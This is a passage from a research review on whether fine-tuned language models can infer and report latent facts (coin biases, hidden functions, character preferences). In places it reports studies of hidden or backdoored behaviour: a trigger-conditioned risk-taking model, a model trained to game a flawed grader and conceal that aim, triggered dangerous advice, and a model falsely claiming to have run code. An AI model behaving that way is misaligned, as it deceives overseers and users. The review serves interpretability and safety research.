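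Low similarity therefore cannot refute the ready-concept view, though the view loses some of its content if any vector with the right effect counts as the concept. Testing what the vectors do is more informative than comparing their directions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* reports such a test for risky choices and insecure code. The vectors for the two behaviours were nearly perpendicular, and when each was used in place of the other, only 10–22% of answers described the behaviour in question, so the vectors differed in function as well as direction. For Locations, one could add the trained vector to a code name and compare the model's activations several layers later with its activations for the word "London". If the two converge, the vector activates the existing concept even though its direction is different.

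Wang and colleagues also checked which words each vector would make more probable if it went straight to the model's output. For the safe-choices vector, these were words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. For the Tokyo vector, they were fragments like "teger" and "URI", with no clear link to Japan. This is only weak evidence that the concept of Tokyo is absent, because a vector at layer 15 normally passes through about 30 more layers before it affects the output.

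### Gemma and 3x + 2

Gemma learned 3x + 2 from one vector, and this is one of the two functions that GPT-3.5 struggled to define. The tests were very different, so Gemma's success is less direct evidence than it seems against the idea that models cannot infer affine functions because they lack a ready concept of them.

GPT-3.5 had to write the whole definition. Wang and colleagues checked whether Gemma's most probable next token was correct, so their questions needed one-token answers, such as the letter of an option in a list. A model that has learned only that the outputs are about three times the inputs will pick 3x + 2 from a list in which nothing else triples the input, and score full marks. Asked to write a definition, it will probably answer 3x and score zero. The same partial knowledge could produce both Gemma's success and GPT-3.5's failure.

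Gemma's training task was also easier, with one function to learn instead of GPT-3.5's 19, and Gemma is a newer model. A fair comparison would require asking Gemma for a full definition of the function and running the code it writes.

Even partial knowledge of 3x + 2 is still evidence about which concepts a model needs. The researchers added the vector at the second layer, where a model has done little more than register the words in its input. The vector may work somewhat like a made-up word for the function, which later layers interpret with the arithmetic they already have. If so, the model needs ready concepts of tripling and adding two, and some way to attach both to one name, but it doesn't need a concept of 3x + 2 itself. This looser requirement is more plausible than the strict one. It also makes a missing concept a much weaker explanation for failures on affine functions, because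 GPT-3.5 surely had the component concepts.

A latent that fits into one vector need not be a simple concept like "risky", because a constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues made Gemma take risks only when a trigger appeared, even though they added the same vector with or without the trigger. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the model picks up information from the trigger when there is one.

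### Where one direction falls short

A rank-1 adapter is the smallest possible. Its matrix B is a single column b and its matrix A is a single row a, so it always adds a multiple of b, and a only sets the size of that multiple at each token. This makes it in effect a steering vector with variable strength. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* compares rank-1 adapters on one layer with rank-32 adapters on all layers. The latent is the model's own trained behaviour: taking risks, writing insecure code, or getting a conversation partner to say "ring" or "spring" without using the word itself. Scores are the share of answers in which the model described this behaviour correctly.

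| Trained behaviour | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | One directly trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Eliciting "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Eliciting "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

For risk and insecure code, one direction is enough. For the word game, it scores 6 to 12 percentage points below the larger adapters. The researchers attribute this gap to the game's greater complexity, which is plausible because describing the behaviour requires identifying both the goal and the target word. But the larger adapters differ in the number of layers as well as in rank, so the gap may be unrelated to the number of directions. The rank-1 scores are also slightly inflated because they come from the best single layer in each setting.

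One vector may do so well partly because the training data is narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran ordinary web text through both versions and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens. This average clearly revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to that subject. When they added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text much like its fine-tuning data.

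The researchers think the model is overfitting. If every training example is about the same thing, a constant push towards that thing lowers the loss on all of them, and the model never has to learn when the push is appropriate. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect. For one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, it also weakened learning of the false facts the researchers were trying to teach.

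The OOCR tasks are just as narrow. In Locations, for instance, every training example includes the same instruction about a GPS company. If the same distances were scattered through varied text, the model would have to learn to apply the concept of Paris only at the code name. A vector added only at the code name could still achieve that, but the researchers chose where to add it. Ordinary training would also have to learn where to apply the concept.

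### When the concept is ready but the evidence is weak

A model can also fail to infer a latent for which it has a ready concept. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to answer the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 examples that named teams from the American South, and the other on 98 that named teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Any large language model has absorbed the stereotypes that connect these regions with politics.

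Terry registered nine political questions in advance and asked the models to answer each with a number from 0 to 9. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the same number at least 95% of the time on eight of the nine. Both fine-tuned copies gave more varied answers, which often shifted a long way but in the same direction for both copies. Neither copy leaned consistently left or right. Both supported gun rights and abortion more strongly than the original model did, and both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always answered 9.

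Terry suggests that the models may only have learned to express opinions, which the original model tends to disclaim having, or that fine-tuning made them less coherent and their answers noisier. The second suggestion has some support, because when Terry asked the fine-tuned models to explain their ratings, they sometimes contradicted those ratings or wrote nonsense.

This should not count as a failure to infer a latent that the data determine, because a list of Southern teams is strong evidence that the speaker comes from the South and weak evidence of anything else. If 55% of Southerners were conservative and 45% liberal, a reader certain of the speaker's region would still put the odds that the speaker is conservative at only 55 to 45, and more Southern teams would not change that. By contrast, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes a model that was trained to give nineteenth-century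 names for birds and began to act as though it lived in that century. Every example in that training data was direct evidence of the period. The comparable latent in Terry's data is the region, but none of the nine questions asked the models where they were from.

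## Does the model fail to learn the latent, or fail to report it?

The Coins task works well for distinguishing a failure to learn a latent from a failure to report it, because the latent is a single number and the model's flip predictions show its estimate of that number.

### Four coins and 122 flips

In the Coins task of *Connecting the Dots*, each fine-tuning run used four coins (KLS, MPQ, PKR and SQM). Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. There were 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and eight with GPT-4. Each run made four passes over 6,000 rows, 1,500 per coin. A row gave the outcome of one flip within one of 15 small programming exercises, such as a function that prints "success" if a bet on the coin wins.

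The best possible rule needs only 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% confidence, and a rough calculation shows why. After n flips of a coin with bias p, the share of heads has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), which is 0.458/√n for a bias of 0.7 and 0.4/√n for 0.8. For an error rate of 10%, the rule's threshold has to lie about 1.28 standard deviations from each bias, and both distances have to fit into the gap of 0.1:

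1.28 × (0.458 + 0.4) / √n = 0.1, so n = (1.28 × 0.858 / 0.1)² ≈ 121

With 1,500 flips, the threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations from each bias, so the chance of error is about three in a million. The real data were even less noisy, because the researchers set the proportions directly. For a coin with a bias of 0.8, heads came up four times as often as tails in every exercise.

### Every run preferred 0.8

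The researchers asked whether a coin was more likely to have landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips. They also swapped the order of the options and asked about tails. In every run, the model favored the answer that matched a bias of 0.8, whichever bias it had been trained on, so the answers taken at face value don't reveal the coin's bias.

The probabilities behind the answers did differ with the training data. Runs trained on 0.8 preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers used the strength of the preference to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all eight GPT-4 runs. If the probabilities were unrelated to the training data, the eight GPT-4 runs, four of each kind, would separate perfectly in the right direction only once in 70 times. The models had therefore learned something about the size of the bias, but someone with a single fine-tuned model and nothing to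 compare it with could not have seen this.

One reason for the uniform answer may be the exaggerated biases that the models had learned. When they predicted flips, they gave heads a probability of about 0.82 for a coin with a bias of 0.7 and about 0.97 for a coin with a bias of 0.8. For a coin with bias p, 80 heads in 100 flips is likelier than 70 heads by a factor of

[C(100, 80) / C(100, 70)] × [p / (1 − p)]¹⁰

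where C(100, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 100 flips. The factor is about 70 for p = 0.82 and about 23 billion for p = 0.97. So a model that reported its own estimates perfectly would choose 80 in every run, and more firmly in the runs trained on 0.8, which is the pattern the researchers found.

They checked this idea by rescoring the answers with the learned values as the correct ones, but the result was inconclusive. The score on the multiple-choice question did not change. On the free-form question, where the model writes a Python class for the coin and fills in its probability of heads, the score rose for GPT-4 and fell for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may therefore have been reporting its exaggerated estimates, while GPT-3.5 wrote numbers that disagreed with its own predictions. However, the free-form test accepts any number within 0.1 of the right one, so an answer of 0.75 passes for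 both 0.7 and 0.8.

Nobody knows why the models exaggerated. A general preference for heads is not the cause, although *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found one in every model it tested with coin flips in the prompt. In the fine-tuned runs the estimates for the tails-favouring coins were mirror images, at about 0.17 and 0.03, and those for fair coins stayed near 0.5. The researchers suggest that earlier training on human feedback had made the models' probabilities more extreme, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service includes some undisclosed step. Ordinary training should have corrected the error. For a coin with a bias of 0.8, a model that gives heads probability q has an average loss of

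−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

For a coin with a bias of 0.8, the expected loss per flip is 0.50 nats if the model predicts q = 0.8, 0.69 if it predicts q = 0.5 and 0.73 if it predicts q = 0.97. The models that exaggerated the bias therefore did worse on their training data than if they had treated the coin as fair, so an unusual feature of the fine-tuning service is a serious possible explanation.

### Biased or fair?

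GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions about the direction of a bias, such as which coin to flip to get heads, but failed when asked whether a coin was biased or fair. Scoring compared how often a model called biased coins biased with how often it called fair coins biased, so a model that called every coin biased got no credit. GPT-4 did very well on both kinds of question.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted flips about equally well, so better learning does not explain GPT-4's advantage. GPT-3.5's predictions differed greatly between fair and biased coins, yet it could not identify which coins were biased. This is the clearest case in the Coins task of a model that learned a latent but failed to report it.

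Judging whether a coin is biased may be harder than it looks. Suppose fine-tuning gives each coin an internal lean s, which is positive for heads, negative for tails and zero for a fair coin. The model can tell which side a coin favors from the sign of s. To tell whether the coin is biased, it has to give the same answer for positive and negative s and a different one for zero, so its answer can't simply rise or fall with s. GPT-4 may have been better at this extra step, and the researchers attribute part of its advantage to better general reasoning.

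### Two scores for the same run

Coins has only one number per coin, and few runs. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a fine-tuning task with many more latents and scores learning and reporting separately. The task has 100 characters, each making one type of purchase, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighs five attributes, such as ceiling height, using random weights between −100 and 100. The training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contained 50 choices per character but none of the weights. A character's name works much like a code name, since nothing about Macbeth suggests how he would weigh ceiling height.

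The researchers then used the model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it was applying, and asked it in separate conversations to state those weights. The correlation between the target weights and those behind the choices measures learning, and the correlation between the weights behind the choices and those the model stated measures reporting. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on the openly available Qwen3 models and measured both correlations at different points in training.

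| Model | Learning | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were asked the same questions, and the weights they stated correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models' reports were therefore not guesses about what most buyers want, but they were much less accurate than those models' choices.

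The Qwen results show that the gap between choices and reports can close without training on reports. Between the two checkpoints, the model's choices improved modestly while its reports went from poor to good. A researcher who stopped at checkpoint 1000 would have concluded that the model could learn these latents but hardly describe them. Smaller Qwen models reached about 0.9 on choices but never learned to report the latents. The reports of the 4B and 8B models (four and eight billion parameters) correlated negatively with their choices.

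Atkinson and colleagues trace the difference to where in the network the adapter stores the preferences. They trained pairs of small adapters, each pair on a new character, with one adapter on the early checkpoint and one on the late checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters scored at least 0.9 on choices but only the one on the late checkpoint reported accurately, so stronger learning cannot explain the contrast. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choices and to reports. Reports relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the adapters that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in those that did not. A preference stored that late may arrive after the model has mostly computed its report.

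If so, forcing the preferences into earlier layers should help. Qwen3-14B could not report accurately after training on all 40 of its layers, but it did markedly better after training on only the first 10, 15 or 20. This fits the earlier finding that Gemma showed more OOCR with one adapter on a well-chosen layer than with adapters on every layer. Qwen3-14B's failure to report therefore came at least partly from training settings, and a larger base model was not the only remedy. The delay is not universal, since the 31B model reported well without a silent phase in a smaller set of runs on Gemma 4.

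### When training suppresses the answer

A model can also fail to report a latent because fine-tuning made the words of the correct answer unlikely. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced each of five ingredients with another, such as butter with olive oil. The model then avoided all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4% before training. But when asked to name any ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48.

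The fine-tuned model also became worse at describing what a professional chef would use, mentioning at least one of the five ingredients for 36% of dishes, down from 93%. It had apparently learned to avoid words like "butter" in general, and it would need those words to name what it avoids. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represented the rule at all.

Agarwal also trained a probe on the model's activations to predict which ingredients the model would leave out of a recipe. The probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient. The model's own answer to "what ingredients would you personally use?" predicted its recipes better than the probe, at 87.8%. This is weak evidence that the model can report the latent, because listing the ingredients for a dish is nearly the same task as writing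 the recipe.

### Silence about information in the prompt

Similar gaps appear without fine-tuning, when the evidence is in the prompt. These results show that models can process information without stating it, but they cannot show what gradient descent stores in the weights.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four open models requests such as booking a flight. They trained probes to detect whether a request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation and whether it would change anything in the world. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the models were much less accurate when asked to classify the same requests in words. But the probes had learned the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled examples and the models saw only four, so part of the gap may be due to the models' unfamiliarity with the categories.

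Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked models to predict points on an unknown curve. Even with no data, the predictions often followed a regular trend, such as a straight line, which the models could not always describe. Their apparent beliefs also changed depending on whether they predicted the points one at a time or all together, so even the result of a numerical test depends partly on how the model is asked. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models read a long random walk through an unfamiliar layout and then had to use the layout in another task. Frontier reasoning models did better than open ones but did not fully solve the task.

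Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by finding information that has little to do with the individual model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tests knowledge from pretraining and finds that a probe can predict better than chance when a model will fail to name something, although the model's own stated rating cannot. But the average failure rate of five other models on the same item predicted the failure better than any probe, so the probe may mostly have detected that some items are hard for models in general. Tools that translate activations into text have a related weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge more than the examined model's.

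### Teaching models to report

A model that has learned a latent but cannot state it might only need practice at stating other latents. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models to state the correct weights for 50 of the 100 characters, then asked about the other 50. Reporting accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The extra training contained no information about the other 50 characters, so it must have helped the models express what they had already learned. It also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not test whether the models report weights by examining their own processing. Training on choices might instead instil a matching tendency to state certain weights.

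In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to whole behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known quirk, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one additional adapter to make each copy describe its own quirk, and tested it on copies that were not used to train it. Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 4B and 14B described their quirks less than 10% of the time without the adapter. Adding it raised the rate to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest. A rank-1 version on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The researchers conclude that the adapter draws out an ability the models already have.

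Its hardest case resembles OOCR more closely. One model had learned 52 habits that all served one aim, to score well with a flawed automatic grader, and its trainers had also taught it to conceal that aim. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but never stated the aim that connected them. The adapter was trained on models with a single behaviour to describe, so the failure may reflect that training more than a general inability to state a common cause.

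These adapters also make models describe behaviours they do not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on eight fine-tuned models. It detected a habit of inserting French phrases on every test prompt, but never detected a habit of switching entirely to French. In failures like this, over 95% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. A fluent report from a model trained to report therefore does not prove that the model learned what it describes.

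Kutsyk and Zieliński offer a better check. They trained a separate reporting adapter for each model and applied this method at five points during the French-switching run. At the first two points, the model had barely learned to switch, and its reports were correct for at most 8% of prompts. At the last three, it switched reliably, and its reports were correct for more than 50%. The reporting method uses the same fine-tuning data at every point, so if it only summarised those data, the reports should have been equally good throughout. The check covered only one behaviour, but it would work for any latent.

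Training a model to report on its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour also start to behave differently, often more like other models. It recommends measuring the behaviour again after training and comparing the reports with a prediction based only on other models. In *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change without a hint, using explanations that fitted the original model. Whether the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour depended on how far that behaviour had drifted. When the researchers also penalised changes in behaviour, some drift remained, but where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time.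 Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

### What a silent answer is worth

How much a failed report says about learning depends on how often models report what they have learned. Let r be the chance that a model states a latent it has learned, and f the chance that it gives the same answer without having learned it. One failed report multiplies the odds that the model did not learn the latent by

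(1 − f) / (1 − r)

Shenoy and colleagues found a reporting rate of under 10% without their adapter. If f is close to zero, that rate gives a factor of at most 1.1, so silence is almost no evidence that the model failed to learn the latent. At a reporting rate of 77.3%, the factor is 4.4. These rates come from trained quirks and may not carry over to hidden cities or functions. But because the factor depends so heavily on r, an experimenter should measure r on latents the model has clearly learned before treating its silence on others as strong evidence that it didn't learn them.

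When a model's predictions on the training task fit the right latent but its answers about that latent do not, training it to report other latents can show whether it only lacked practice at reporting. For Coins, one could train a model on flips of 100 coins, teach it to state the biases of 50, and ask about the other 50. If it only lacked practice, its answers should match the probabilities it uses to predict flips, even where those probabilities exaggerate the coins' true biases.

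Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested for hidden behaviours without needing the model to report them. They fine-tuned only a small share of a model's trainable parameters on open examples of a suspected behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned it faster than models without it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, was known to claim falsely that it had run code. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters on that behaviour produced 64% of the effect of training the full adapter. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, training the same share produced none of the effect.

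The same idea could help with cases like the one in which GPT-3.5 was trained on distances to Ankara under a code name and identified the city as Istanbul. A researcher could take a current open model that makes the same mistake and train one copy to say that the code name means Ankara and another to say that it means a different Turkish city that is about as well known. If the first copy learned faster, and a model that had never seen the distances learned both answers at the same rate, then the original model had learned something from the distances that its answers did not reveal.

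## Why an unlabelled mixture of functions is hard to identify

In the Mixture of Functions task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned to predict the training outputs almost perfectly, but when given a list of five functions, they could rarely pick the two that produced those outputs. This resembles the gap between Macbeth's choices and the model's account of them, except that here the latent has no name in the training data.

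Each run in *Connecting the Dots* used two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, ⌊x/2⌋ (half of x, rounded down) and x mod 2 (0 for even x, 1 for odd x). The 20 GPT-3.5 runs and 10 GPT-4 runs covered the ten possible pairs. Each of the 6,000 documents in a run shows three inputs between −99 and 98 with their outputs, so each run contains about 9,000 examples of each function, more than three times the number of plain examples per function in the Functions task. A shortage of data therefore probably does not explain the failure.

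Every document opens with one of four instructions, such as "Compute the output for the given input", and none indicates that there is more than one function. Half of the documents write the numbers as "x = 4" and "y = 3", and the other half give only the numbers. The researchers wanted to be able to ask about y, but also to question the model without these letters, because it might otherwise have associated the functions with them, much as it could with a code name.

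### What one document reveals

Suppose a document uses either x − 1 or 3x throughout, and its first input is −9. The answer is −10 under x − 1 and −27 under 3x. Nothing in the prompt indicates which function applies, so the best prediction gives each answer a probability of ½. If the answer turns out to be −27, only 3x fits, and the model should answer 60 and −12 with certainty when the next two inputs are 20 and −4.

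A handful of documents is enough to identify the pair. No two of the five functions agree on more than two of the 198 inputs, so one answer nearly always gives away the document's function. A careful reader would go wrong mainly if every document so far had happened to use the same function. After n documents the probability of that is

2 × (½)ⁿ

which is about 0.2% for ten documents.

To score the predictions, the researchers used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities p and the correct ones p* over all possible outputs y:

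TVD(p, p*) = ½ Σ |p(y) − p*(y)|

The score is 1 minus the total variation distance (TVD), averaged over prompts. A model that puts all its probability on x − 1 gives −10 a probability of 1 and −27 a probability of 0. Its distance from the correct distribution is ½(½ + ½) = ½, so it scores 0.5 on the first answer. It could still score 1 on the second and third answers by inferring the function from the prompt.

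In practice, the researchers drew 256 answers per prompt and computed 1 − 2|q − ½|, where q is the share of answers that matched a particular one of the two correct outputs. They present this as equivalent to the definition, but it is stricter, because a model that always follows one function gets 0 instead of 0.5. Because of sampling noise, even a perfect model would score about 0.95. The near-perfect results therefore imply that the models split their first answers almost evenly between the two functions.

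Only the first answer requires the model to have learned the pair. The second and third require it to infer from the prompt which rule is at work. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies that ability on artificial sequences in which hidden weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next. Transformers can learn to estimate these weights from the sequence itself. A model that does this doesn't need to store or describe any particular mixture.

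### Naming both functions and no others

The main test question is "Which of the following functions could I have chosen above?", with all five functions listed as options. An answer counts as correct only if it contains both of the right letters and no others. "Above" refers to a document in the training format that the researchers placed before the question. The document contains three random inputs, with each output replaced by the word "redacted". Adding it raised scores, possibly because it put the model in the state it normally reaches just before a first prediction, when both functions are still possible.

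Other questions asked how many functions there were or what values the output could take. The models also beat the baseline on at least the number of functions and the largest or smallest output, but simple strategies can do fairly well on some of these questions.

| Question | Correct answer for x − 1 and 3x | What a simple strategy would score |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these five functions could I have chosen? | x − 1 and 3x | 10% by guessing a pair |
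| How many functions could I have chosen from, 1 to 5? | 2 | 20% by guessing a number |
| What is the largest value y could take when x = 19? | 57 | 50% by predicting the next output as in training |
| Which of these five values could y take when x = 19? | 18 and 57 | 10% by guessing a pair |

GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on the main question but still did poorly. Judging by the scales of the published plots, it found the exact pair less than about 20% of the time, and GPT-4 less than about 30%. The plots show GPT-3.5 below this level even when the options were only classes such as "addition" and "multiplication". So trouble with exact constants, which may explain some failures on named functions, is not the problem here.

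A model that knew one function for certain and guessed the other would score 25%. But exact matching can also hide a good deal of partial knowledge. If a model includes each right function with probability a and each wrong one with probability b, independently, its score is

a²(1 − b)³

In this example, a model must name exactly the two correct functions out of five. It includes each correct function with probability a and each wrong one with probability b, independently. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the model clearly favours the correct functions but scores only 17%. With a = b = 0.4, it can't tell correct functions from wrong ones, names two functions on average and scores 3%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have known quite a lot about each function separately, even if it rarely named the exact pair.

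The success on the other questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Every run used exactly two functions, so we don't know whether a model trained on three would have answered "three". The researchers could compare the trained models only with untrained ones. When forced to choose a letter, untrained GPT-3.5 gave the right answer a probability of about 20%, and untrained GPT-4 gave it substantially less. On the question about the largest value, a model could ignore the wording, predict the next output as it did in training, and be right half the time. The plotted scores on these questions stay below about 60%, so that explanation remains possible.

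GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, given 10, 100 or 200 training documents in its prompt, beat the baseline on most of these questions. It did worse overall than the fine-tuned models, and its scores fell as the number of documents rose, even though ten documents almost always determine the pair of functions. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from the question, or from GPT-3.5's limited ability to keep two rules apart. That part would remain even if fine-tuning had stored the pair well.

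### Does the missing name matter?

The mixture differs from the Functions task in three ways that could each make it harder. The latent has no code name, the rule changes from one document to the next, and the correct answer is a set. The experiment introduced all three together, so its results cannot show how much each contributes.

Missing concepts are a less likely cause. GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time when the function had a name, and in the mixture it only had to recognise x − 1 in a list. Computational hardness is also a less likely cause, since there are only ten possible pairs of functions and gradient descent found a nearly perfect solution to the training task.

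*Connecting the Dots* uses the mixture to test whether models depend on a code name. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that the name mattered and suggested that fine-tuning could make any prompt in the right format, or even any prompt at all, evoke the function. This is plausible because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that appear even when the model processes unrelated web text.

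One of the researchers replied that the models were much more reliable at the training task than at stating the latent, so a model that learns to predict a function's outputs does not necessarily learn to describe the function. Giving the function a name does not guarantee this either. In a follow-up check on the named functions, the researcher compared how well each run predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range with how often it defined the function correctly, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. One run predicted 82% of such outputs correctly for 1.75x but gave definitions such as 3.5x and 2x.

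The best evidence that models can infer a latent structure without being given a name for it comes from fine-tuning on risky choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and then asked them to describe their own predisposition when choosing between lotteries. The models could answer that they were risk-seeking, even though the training examples showed only choices between a risky and a safe option in various invented scenarios and, as Wang and colleagues explain, never labelled either option as risky.

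The perfect scores for risky choices in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* come from a repeat of this experiment on Gemma 2 9B. None of the questions used a code name. One asked whether the model preferred risk or safety. Another told the model that fine-tuning had given it a particular way of choosing between lotteries and asked what that was. A third asked for a rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

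The risky-choice result makes it hard to attribute the mixture failure to the missing name alone. "You" is arguably a name too, one that pretraining has already linked to descriptions of character and preferences, but the questions about the mixture also had a pointer, the redacted document in the training format. The result doesn't show whether a name would help with functions, because "risky" is a single familiar trait that fits every example in the training data.

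### A rule that changes between documents

Models report their behaviour less well when it varies from prompt to prompt. For example, the Gemma model could not report its own risk trigger. Wang and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on this task, so the failure may depend on the model or the training. Kutsyk and Zieliński studied seven hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions, such as giving dangerous advice when the prompt mentions the sea. The fine-tuned models never described three of these correctly without help. With Kutsyk and Zieliński's reporting adapters, they gave at least some correct reports for all seven.

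A mixture should be harder to describe than a triggered behaviour. With a trigger, the prompt determines which rule applies, but in the mixture the same prompt can have two correct answers, which only a comparison across documents reveals. A single steering vector would have to evoke x − 1 and 3x about equally, without evoking a third function between them.

The training task may also teach the model to commit to one function. The first answer in a document shows which function applies, and the other function is wrong for the rest of that document. A model that carried this habit over to the test question would give the letter of only one function. It would score zero even if it chose x − 1 half the time and 3x the other half, as it learned to do in training.

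### An answer with more than one part

Agarwal's recipe model shows a similar difficulty with lists. It avoided five ingredients but could hardly name any of them. Agarwal tried to fix this by adding 20 examples, about 2% of the training data, in which the model correctly listed all five, but this did not increase the number it named. Agarwal concludes that the failure is specific to listing the constraints on request.

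This is only weak evidence about the mixture. The recipe model had learned to avoid the words it needed for its answer, while the models in the mixture experiment only had to write letters. The result also comes from one small model in one domain, and 20 examples may have been too few.

The evidence suggests that the difficulty comes more from the changing rule and the all-or-nothing scoring than from the missing name, but this evidence is indirect because each comparison also changes the model, the latent or the kind of question.

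### Separating the causes

Later studies of mixtures have mostly addressed other questions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) fine-tunes a model on transcripts from two policies, or fixed ways of responding, called Alice and Bob. Each response to a multiple-choice question starts with the policy's name, and the fine-tuned model approximates a mixture of the two. The names let the researchers see which policy the model follows. Similar labels would be easy to add to the functions, but they would also show the model that there are two functions.

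A controlled experiment could instead keep the same base model, functions and amount of data and vary one feature at a time. For the pair x − 1 and 3x, it might use these conditions:

| Training documents | Question | Code name? | Rule changes? | Answer is a set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 in every document | Which function? | No | No | No |
| Both outputs for every input | Which functions? | No | No | Yes |
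| x − 1 or 3x | Could 3x have produced the outputs? | No | Yes | No |
| x − 1 or 3x | Which functions? | No | Yes | Yes |
| x − 1 or 3x, with one code name for the whole task | Which functions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If models failed even with a single unnamed function, the missing name could well be the cause after all. If they succeeded there but failed when every document showed both outputs, the difficulty would be in giving a two-part answer. If they could list both functions in that condition but could not recognise 3x when the rule changed between documents, the changing rule would be the cause. Using a shared code name would test whether a name helps when the other difficulties remain.

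Raw scores would not be comparable across these conditions, because guessing succeeds 20% of the time with one function, 10% with a pair and 50% with a yes-or-no question. A fairer measure would be how much more often models choose a function when it was in their training data than when it was not. In the two-function conditions, each function belongs to four of the ten pairs, so models trained on the other six pairs provide the comparison.

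Another test, which needs no new training data, is to ask a model fine-tuned on the original mixture to name one function that might have produced the outputs, and to repeat the question a hundred times. If about half of the answers were x − 1 and the other half 3x, the model would have learned both functions and be able to name each of them, and would fail only at giving both in the same answer.

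## Can a model combine latents it has learned separately?

Some questions require a model to combine two latents, for example by feeding the output of one hidden function into another. A model could state each latent perfectly and still fail such a question. *Connecting the Dots* considers the models of its time unlikely to draw dangerous conclusions from scattered evidence, partly because this would take much more complex reasoning than the paper's tasks did.

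### Composing hidden functions

The Functions task directly tests whether a model can combine functions it has learned separately. After training on functions under code names, GPT-3.5 had to predict the output of short programs that used two of them. Some programs composed the functions, as in f(g(5)), and others added or subtracted their outputs, as in f(22) − g(98). For functions it had seen only in plain input-output examples, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by 6% on composition and by 20% on addition and subtraction. The baseline was calculated by comparing the model's answers with the correct answers for other inputs.

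These gains came after the model had practiced combining eight other functions. In about 16,000 training examples it composed two of them, and in another 16,000 it added or subtracted their outputs. The researchers included this practice because the test was otherwise too hard for the model. They also kept the test inputs between −15 and 14 to avoid large intermediate values.

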